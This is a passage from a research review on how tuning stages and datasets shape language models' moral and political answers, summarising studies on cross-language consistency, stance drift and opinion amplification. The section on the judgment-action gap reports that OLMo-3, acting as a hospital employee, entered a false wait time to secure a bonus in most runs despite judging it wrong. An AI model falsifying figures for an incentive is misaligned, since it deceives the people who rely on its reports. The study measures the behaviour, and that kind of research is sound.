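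English-heavy training text could make a model's moral responses similar across languages even before any tuning. Hämmerl and colleagues found some evidence of this in XLM-R, whose moral scores in German and Chinese correlated with its English scores at 0.95 and 0.94. The correlations were lower (0.89 and 0.91) for separate models of each language. Pretraining on more text in other languages might not be enough to change this. Farid and colleagues searched the training data of OLMo-2-32B for passages that matched its answers, and 89 percent of the web pages matching its Chinese answers were in Chinese. Yet in their wider tests, models reasoned in much the same way across languages. Matching phrases don't show what caused an answer, however.

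In the same search, only 2.8 percent of the documents matching OLMo's English answers came from post-training. Post-training could still have a large effect on the model's moral answers, because its data make up a tiny part of all training data and would produce few matches either way.

Machine translation could hide real differences between cultures, because a translated vignette keeps the assumptions of the English original. Bad translations also add differences that have nothing to do with morality. In MultiTP's quality check, a single rater gave the Polish translations an average of 2.3 out of 5. Translation can't be the only problem, because models also failed to reflect cultural differences in Vida and colleagues' study, which used the Moral Machine's own translations. Models also still did better in English on Farid and colleagues' native judgments.

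**Option labels** could make a model look culturally neutral. A model that always answers "1", like the OLMo model in Oh and Demberg's balanced dilemmas, shows hardly any preferences in any language. The three models that Vida and colleagues describe as choosing at random may have always answered "1" too. Labels can't explain MultiTP's results, though, because its prompts had none and the order of the groups made little difference.

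Evidence on whether training after pretraining changes cultural variation is mixed. Llama-3-70B's cultural dimensions hardly changed with tuning, but that comparison used 30 dilemmas and did not vary the language. Hämmerl and colleagues found that a version of XLM-R trained on matching sentences in different languages gave much more similar moral scores across them, and they believe this training essentially removed cultural differences. It pulls translations toward the same representation, which ordinary assistant tuning does not directly aim to do. Some of the lost differences may also have been errors, such as misreading the German word "Gift" (poison), and correcting those does not remove cultural variation.

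Assistant tuning may therefore make a model's answers more similar across languages, but there is hardly any direct evidence that it does. English-heavy pretraining is a better-supported explanation for the similarity, and poor comprehension probably explains much of the remaining variation. If so, a developer who wanted a model's answers in Hindi to reflect the views of Hindi speakers would need to change more than its post-training.

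## Which stages and recipes of tuning move moral answers

Post-training has several stages, and any of them could make a finished model judge a dilemma differently from its base model. Two stages could also shift the answer in opposite directions and partly cancel each other out.

Checkpoints saved after each stage help to separate the effects. If $m$ is a moral measurement, such as a care score, then

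$$m_{\text{final}} - m_{\text{base}} = (m_{\text{SFT}} - m_{\text{base}}) + (m_{\text{DPO}} - m_{\text{SFT}}) + (m_{\text{final}} - m_{\text{DPO}}).$$

Suppose a model's care score is 2.8 before tuning, 4.1 after SFT, 4.3 after DPO and 4.2 after reinforcement learning. SFT then accounts for 1.3 of the total rise of 1.4. DPO added only 0.2 here, but each stage starts from the model the previous one produced, so the same DPO stage might add much more after SFT on different data.

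A second design applies two different tuning recipes to the same base model. Any real difference between the tuned models must then come from post-training. This design doesn't need a usable answer from the base model, so it avoids most of the format problems. But a recipe combines data, methods and formats, and comparing two recipes can't show which of these caused the difference.

### Calling an option wrong and then taking it

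Reblitz-Richardson used both designs to study the difference between acting and judging described earlier. The paper calls this difference the judgment-action gap, and its clearest form is a model taking an option that it has called wrong.

In the hospital scenario, the true average wait is 38 minutes. The bonus requires an average below 30 and covers three jobs, including Dana's. Dana can enter 38 minutes, enter 29, or ask for an extension. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct consistently judged that Dana should enter the true figure, but when it answered as Dana, it entered 29 minutes in 20 of 32 runs.

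Each scenario's twin, the version without the incentive, is necessary because a model may choose differently as actor and as judge even with nothing to gain. If $p_{\text{act}}$ and $p_{\text{judge}}$ are the probabilities of the rule-breaking option in the two roles, the part of the gap due to the incentive is

$$E = (p_{\text{act}} - p_{\text{judge}}) - (p_{\text{act}}^{\text{twin}} - p_{\text{judge}}^{\text{twin}}).$$

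For OLMo-3, on a selected set of scenarios, the four probabilities were 0.44, 0.26, 0.28 and 0.16. The gap was 0.18 with the incentive and 0.12 without it, so about 0.06 is attributable to the incentive (0.054 before rounding). Part of the gap on the twins probably arose because the model reasoned before judging but had to act immediately.

The study's best-known figure is that OLMo-3 acted against its own judgment on one in five scenarios. On 19 percent of the selected scenarios, it judged another option right but took the rule-breaking one in most of its runs, compared with 10 percent on the twins. Reblitz-Richardson kept a scenario only if the model's judgment was stable and it broke the rule in at least 15 percent of its runs, so the 19 percent applies only to scenarios where the model sometimes broke the rule. The difference from the twins is barely distinguishable from zero on this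 measure (interval 0.00 to 0.19), though the probabilities give a clearer result (0.021 to 0.086). On all 586 scenarios, with no such selection and with immediate answers in both roles, the incentive added 1.8 percentage points.

Most of that effect was already there after SFT, when $E$ was 0.015. DPO changed $E$ by −0.001 and reinforcement learning changed it by +0.004, but the reinforcement learning change disappears after adjusting for how much sharper the model's probabilities had become. The base model had an $E$ of 0.017, but it could read only plain text, so this figure can't show whether the gap came from pretraining.

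With nothing at stake, the model leaned further toward the rule-breaking option as actor than as judge, and DPO widened this gap from 0.021 after SFT to 0.033. The increase remained after adjusting for sharper probabilities. The gap also grew by 0.017 at the DPO stage of Tulu 3, Ai2's recipe for Llama-3.1, which is a different base model. Both increases are small, and the developers presumably didn't intend them.

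### One set of weights, two recipes

The comparison of recipes gives the clearest causal result. Each tuned model read all 586 scenarios in its own chat template:

| Tuned model | Who tuned it | Effect of the incentive, $E$ | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Meta | 0.028 | 0.020 to 0.036 |
| Tulu 3, from Llama-3.1-8B | Ai2 | 0.001 | −0.007 to 0.010 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | Ai2 | 0.018 | 0.008 to 0.029 |
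| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Alibaba | −0.008 | −0.023 to 0.009 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, reasoning off | OpenAI | −0.001 | −0.011 to 0.008 |

The first two models started from the same pretrained weights, but only Meta's shows the gap. The difference between them on the same scenarios is 0.027 (0.017 to 0.037). Pretraining alone therefore doesn't determine whether a tuned Llama-3.1-8B follows its own judgment under pressure. The developer doesn't predict this either, since Ai2 made both Tulu 3 and OLMo-3. Differences between recipes may also explain why tuning changed moral representations in opposite ways in Llama and Qwen, though those models have different bases as well.

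Tulu 3 had no measurable gap even after SFT, so Reblitz-Richardson infers that the difference between the two recipes arises early in Tulu's training. That follows only if the Llama base model had a gap and Tulu's SFT removed it. If the base model had none, Tulu 3 never acquired one, and Meta's version could have acquired its gap at any stage. Reblitz-Richardson tested only the finished version of Meta's model, so the results can't show which stage it was.

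A small gap does not mean good conduct, since a model that judges it right to make the false entry and then makes it has no gap. The measure also covers only one kind of moral answer, the response to an incentive, and does not show how a model ranks care against loyalty.

Reblitz-Richardson's preferred explanation is that post-training teaches a model to pursue whatever goal its prompt supplies, which has little to do with ethics. On this account, the incentive gives the actor a goal, while the judge treats the same sentence as a fact about someone else. This would explain why the gap appears in models that can state the rule, but the study didn't test it directly.

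### Reasoning favors the written rule

A model's answer also depends on whether it reasons first, as many recipes now train models to do. Reblitz-Richardson had the two models with a gap write up to 512 tokens about what was at stake before they acted. In a control condition, the models instead restated the situation at similar length without evaluating it.

Reasoning lowered the probability of the rule-breaking option by 0.35 in Llama-3.1 and 0.077 in OLMo-3. These two drops aren't comparable, because OLMo-3 finished its reasoning within the limit in only 8 percent of runs, compared with 90 percent for Llama-3.1. In OLMo-3, adding a sentence to the restatement that named the rule produced about a third of the effect.

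Reasoning reduced rule-breaking by about the same proportion whether or not there was an incentive, so it didn't specifically counter temptation. With reasoning, Llama-3.1's probability of breaking a rule was 30 percent of the control's in scenarios with an incentive and 32 percent in the matched scenarios without one. For OLMo-3, the figures were 72 and 73 percent.

In nearly all these scenarios, the rule also protects people. Reblitz-Richardson therefore built 264 more in which following a written approval procedure lets an absent third party suffer a loss. The model can follow the procedure, openly depart from it and prevent the loss, or contact the approver, which is too late to prevent the loss. Reasoning made the protective departure less likely in both models, by 0.076 in OLMo-3 and 0.050 in Llama-3.1. OLMo-3 moved toward following the procedure, and Llama-3.1 mostly toward contacting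 the approver. GPT-OSS-20B chose the departure in 54 percent of scenarios without reasoning and 25 percent with it. The only human check was by Reblitz-Richardson, who read ten scenarios and favored the departure in nine.

All these departures are from office procedures, so the result may not extend to promises or killing. It suggests that when a reasoning model gives a stricter moral answer than an ordinary model, greater attention to the stated rule may explain the difference better than greater concern for the people affected.

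### Supervised fine-tuning sets most stances

Researchers have to control the training data to learn where a model's positions come from. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) did this with four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families. At intervals during training, they asked each model 550 questions on 11 topics, such as abortion, immigration and the death penalty. GPT-4o then estimated the probability that each reply supported the topic, opposed it or was neutral. A model's stance is the average of these probabilities.

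The researchers fine-tuned each model on one of two public datasets, both meant to teach general helpfulness. WildChat contains real conversations with GPT-3.5, while Alpaca contains instructions and answers generated by an earlier OpenAI model. On immigration, training the 3B Llama model on WildChat raised its share of neutral replies by 38 percentage points, and the share was close to its peak after only 9 percent of the training. Training on Alpaca barely changed the share of neutral replies but raised the share of supportive ones by 15 points.

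These shifts match the data, in which 72 percent of the WildChat conversations related to the test topics were neutral, whereas 67 percent of the Alpaca examples were supportive. In a sample of 500 neutral WildChat conversations, 62 percent resembled refusals and only 38 percent gave a balanced discussion. A model can thus learn to avoid moral controversy from data not collected for that purpose.

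Bhatia and colleagues report that the next stage, preference optimization on the widely used UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF datasets, had little effect on the stances. They attribute this to the preferred and rejected answers differing mostly in length, tone and style, which gives a model little information about which position to take.

The explanation is convincing, but "little" is more accurate for some topics than others. Training on UltraFeedback raised support for climate action by 27 points with one algorithm and 20 with another. Both increases were larger than the increase in support for immigration from training on Alpaca. Changes on abortion were mostly around 10 points or less.

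To test the explanation, the researchers had another model write a supportive and an opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. They then trained on these pairs, with either the supportive or the opposing answer marked as preferred. They compared DPO with two other algorithms. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a reinforcement learning method common in RLHF, with a penalty for moving away from the SFT model. SimPO resembles DPO but drops the comparison with the SFT model, and largely stops pushing once the preferred answer leads by a fixed margin. These are the changes on immigration for the 3B Llama model after SFT on WildChat:

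| Algorithm | Support, when training preferred support | Opposition, when training preferred opposition |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0 points | +8 points |
| DPO | +53 points | +46 points |
| SimPO | +15 points | +2 points |

DPO can override a stance from SFT if the preference data contain a strong enough contrast. Bhatia and colleagues attribute the differences between algorithms to their objectives, and PPO did move the model further when its penalty was weaker. But the DPO runs also used a learning rate twenty times as high as the other two algorithms, which could account for part of DPO's larger effect. PPO doesn't always preserve stances either, since it raised opposition to progressive economic policies by 54 points in another of their fine-tuned models.

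### Training on a known mixture of opinions

Real datasets contain many opinions in unknown proportions. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) set the proportions themselves. They took American survey questions on which the majority answers of two groups differ, such as Democrats and Republicans or college graduates and people with less schooling. They then built eleven training sets from these questions, with one group's share of the answers rising from 0 to 100 percent in steps of 10.

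They trained three base models along five paths. All five began with SFT, and four continued with DPO, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), or both in either order. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to one question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. In the main comparison, the last stage used the chosen mixture and any earlier stages used a balanced one.

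Let $p$ be the first group's share of the training answers, and let $n_1$ and $n_2$ be the numbers of test questions on which the model gives the first and second group's majority answer. The agreement score and amplification score are

$$\text{Agr}(p) = \frac{n_1}{n_1+n_2}, \qquad \text{Amp}(p) = \begin{cases}\text{Agr}(p)-p & \text{if } p>0.5,\\ p-\text{Agr}(p) & \text{if } p<0.5.\end{cases}$$

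Suppose 70 percent of the training answers are Democratic, and the model then gives the Democratic answer to 84 of 100 questions and the Republican answer to the other 16. Its agreement score is 0.84, and its amplification is 0.84 − 0.70 = +0.14, or 14 points.

Here are the actual averages for political party, over the eight mixtures between 10 and 90 percent that were not balanced. The test questions are ones that the training data had covered in other words:

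| Training path | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | OLMo-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | +13.8 | +14.6 | +16.8 |
| SFT, DPO | +17.9 | +17.3 | +16.1 |
| SFT, GRPO | +11.4 | +1.9 | +13.1 |
| SFT, DPO, GRPO | +0.2 | +6.1 | +4.0 |
| SFT, GRPO, DPO | +17.3 | +17.6 | +8.1 |

Some of the amplification comes from the scoring method. Liu and colleagues record only the most probable option, so a model that learned a 70–30 mixture perfectly and gave the Democratic answer a probability of 0.70 on every question would be scored as Democratic on all of them. They therefore repeated the analysis with full probabilities. Amplification shrank, most of all after SFT, but remained.

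That check is weaker than it looks because the two parties' answers are often close. Suppose 55 percent of Democrats and 45 percent of Republicans choose an option. A model that gives the option a probability of 0.70 because it copied its training data exactly would exceed the Democrats' own rate and get the maximum Democratic score. The amplification is still real for a user who sees only the model's top answer, but it is less certain that the model's probabilities became more partisan than the data.

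The order of stages mattered too. Liu and colleagues suggest that after DPO, a model is so confident that most of its sampled answers agree, leaving little for a later GRPO stage to learn from. Consistent with this, DPO followed by GRPO amplified least but was also worst at removing an existing preference. For partisan Llama models, a second round of SFT on a roughly balanced mixture always restored equal agreement. DPO needed a clear majority of opposing answers to do the same for the most partisan models. With DPO followed by GRPO, no mixture worked for 4 of the 11 starting models.

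In both studies, SFT appears to influence a model's positions more than any other stage. However, Liu and colleagues used a learning rate for SFT that was forty times the rate for DPO and GRPO. Developers usually use lower learning rates in the later stages too, so the finding describes typical recipes, but it doesn't show that SFT is inherently more influential than the other methods.

Two models with the same score at the end of training can also differ in how easily an instruction changes their answers, and a single moral profile taken at that point would not show the difference. Among models with two training stages, some leaned Democratic after both, while others were neutral after the first and leaned Democratic after the second. An instruction to ignore the question and give the Republican answer changed 14 percent of the Democratic answers in the first group and 39 percent in the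 second.

### From political stances to moral foundations

Neither study measured moral foundations or gave models moral dilemmas. Some of the topics are moral, including abortion and the death penalty, but a stance on abortion doesn't show how much weight a model gives to care or sanctity, since people on both sides appeal to care.

The results probably carry over best to questionnaires. Blumenau and Lauderdale showed that liberals and conservatives differ far more on abstract MFQ items than on concrete vignettes, so training that moves a model toward one party's survey answers might well shift its MFQ scores but hardly change its vignette ratings. The WildChat result may also apply to dilemmas, since a model that has learned to avoid taking sides could appear to prefer inaction when forced to choose. No one has tested either guess.

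Before training, all three of Liu and colleagues' models chose the first option on at least 94.9 percent of the questions, so the researchers didn't score their opinions. The experiments therefore show how training data move a model's answers, but not how those answers differ from the base model's opinions.

There is much less evidence from dilemmas. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* describes someone who witnesses a crime committed by a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative. The crimes range from padding an expense claim by $20 to beating somebody until they need hospital care. The model is asked whether reporting the crime is right, whether people report it, and whether it would report it itself. Six tuned models nearly always answered that reporting is right, but predicted that people do it only about half the time, and less often when the culprit is a friend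 or relative. Their answers about what they would do themselves mostly matched their answers about what is right.

The study then tested the Instruct and Think versions of OLMo 3 7B and OLMo 3.1 32B on the same questions. Tuning type and model size both affected the gap between "should" and "would" answers, but not in a uniform pattern. Some versions were less likely to favor predicted human behavior. The paper suggests that post-training may contribute to the preference for what ought to be done, but all four models are tuned, so the comparison shows only that tuned models can differ. The Think models also reason before they answer, and that alone could change a verdict, as it did in Reblitz-Richardson's scenarios.

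### Learned positions or a selected character

Two broad accounts explain how tuning could change a moral answer. In the first, a model learns the positions in its tuning data, much as it learns to format a list. In the second, pretraining has already taught the model to imitate many kinds of writers and speakers, including polite and helpful ones. Under this account, tuning mostly selects one of these characters, and the model takes on that character's moral opinions as well as its manners.

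The accounts differ most clearly in what they predict when researchers vary the recipe and the base model separately:

| Comparison | If tuning teaches positions | If tuning selects a character |
|---|---|---|
| Two recipes with different moral content, one base | Answers differ as the content does | Answers are alike, provided both recipes select the same character |
| One recipe, two bases | Answers are alike | Answers differ with what each base learned about such characters |
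| Moral questions that the tuning data don't cover | Little change | A change in keeping with the character |

The results in the first row suggest that models learn positions from their tuning data. The same base models took different stances when tuned on WildChat than when tuned on Alpaca, and in each case the stances resembled those in the dataset. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, one Llama base model's answers ranged from almost wholly Republican to almost wholly Democratic, depending on the SFT mixture. Models tuned from the same weights with Meta's recipe and with Tulu 3 also behaved differently, although nobody knows which examples were responsible.

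The second account could still hold if the recipes selected different characters. For example, WildChat might select a guarded assistant and Alpaca an agreeable one. But if every difference between recipes counts as a different character, the account no longer predicts anything about recipes on one base. Testing it requires an independent sign of which character a recipe has selected, such as the model's tone on subjects unrelated to morality.

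The third row is the best evidence for the second account. When Liu and colleagues trained models on one party's answers to half of the questions, the models also moved toward that party on the other half, though less far. Since the training examples didn't contain those answers, the base model must have learned from its pretraining text which opinions tend to go together, and training on some of them led it to express others. The speed of the change under WildChat also fits this account, since a model can presumably adopt a familiar manner faster than it can learn eleven separate positions.

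The closest evidence for the second row comes from Itzhak and colleagues, who swapped instruction data between two pretrained models. The models' cognitive biases depended more on the pretrained weights than on the instruction data. The experiment didn't test moral questions, and no one seems to have repeated it with moral foundations or dilemmas.

The accounts are compatible. The evidence on political stances suggests that tuning data strongly affect answers to the questions they cover, and that associations from pretraining spread some of the change to other questions. If moral answers work the same way, a developer who adds examples about kindness may also change a model's answers about authority, in a direction that depends on the base model.

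The examples don't have to be about values, either. Liu and colleagues used their partisan Llama models to answer ordinary test questions, including school mathematics, and fine-tuned smaller models on those answers. The smaller models moved toward their teacher's side on the survey questions, even when student and teacher came from different model families. Developers often tune on text written by other models, as the makers of WildChat and Alpaca did. Someone who checks only the moral examples in a recipe could therefore miss part of what moved the model's moral answers.
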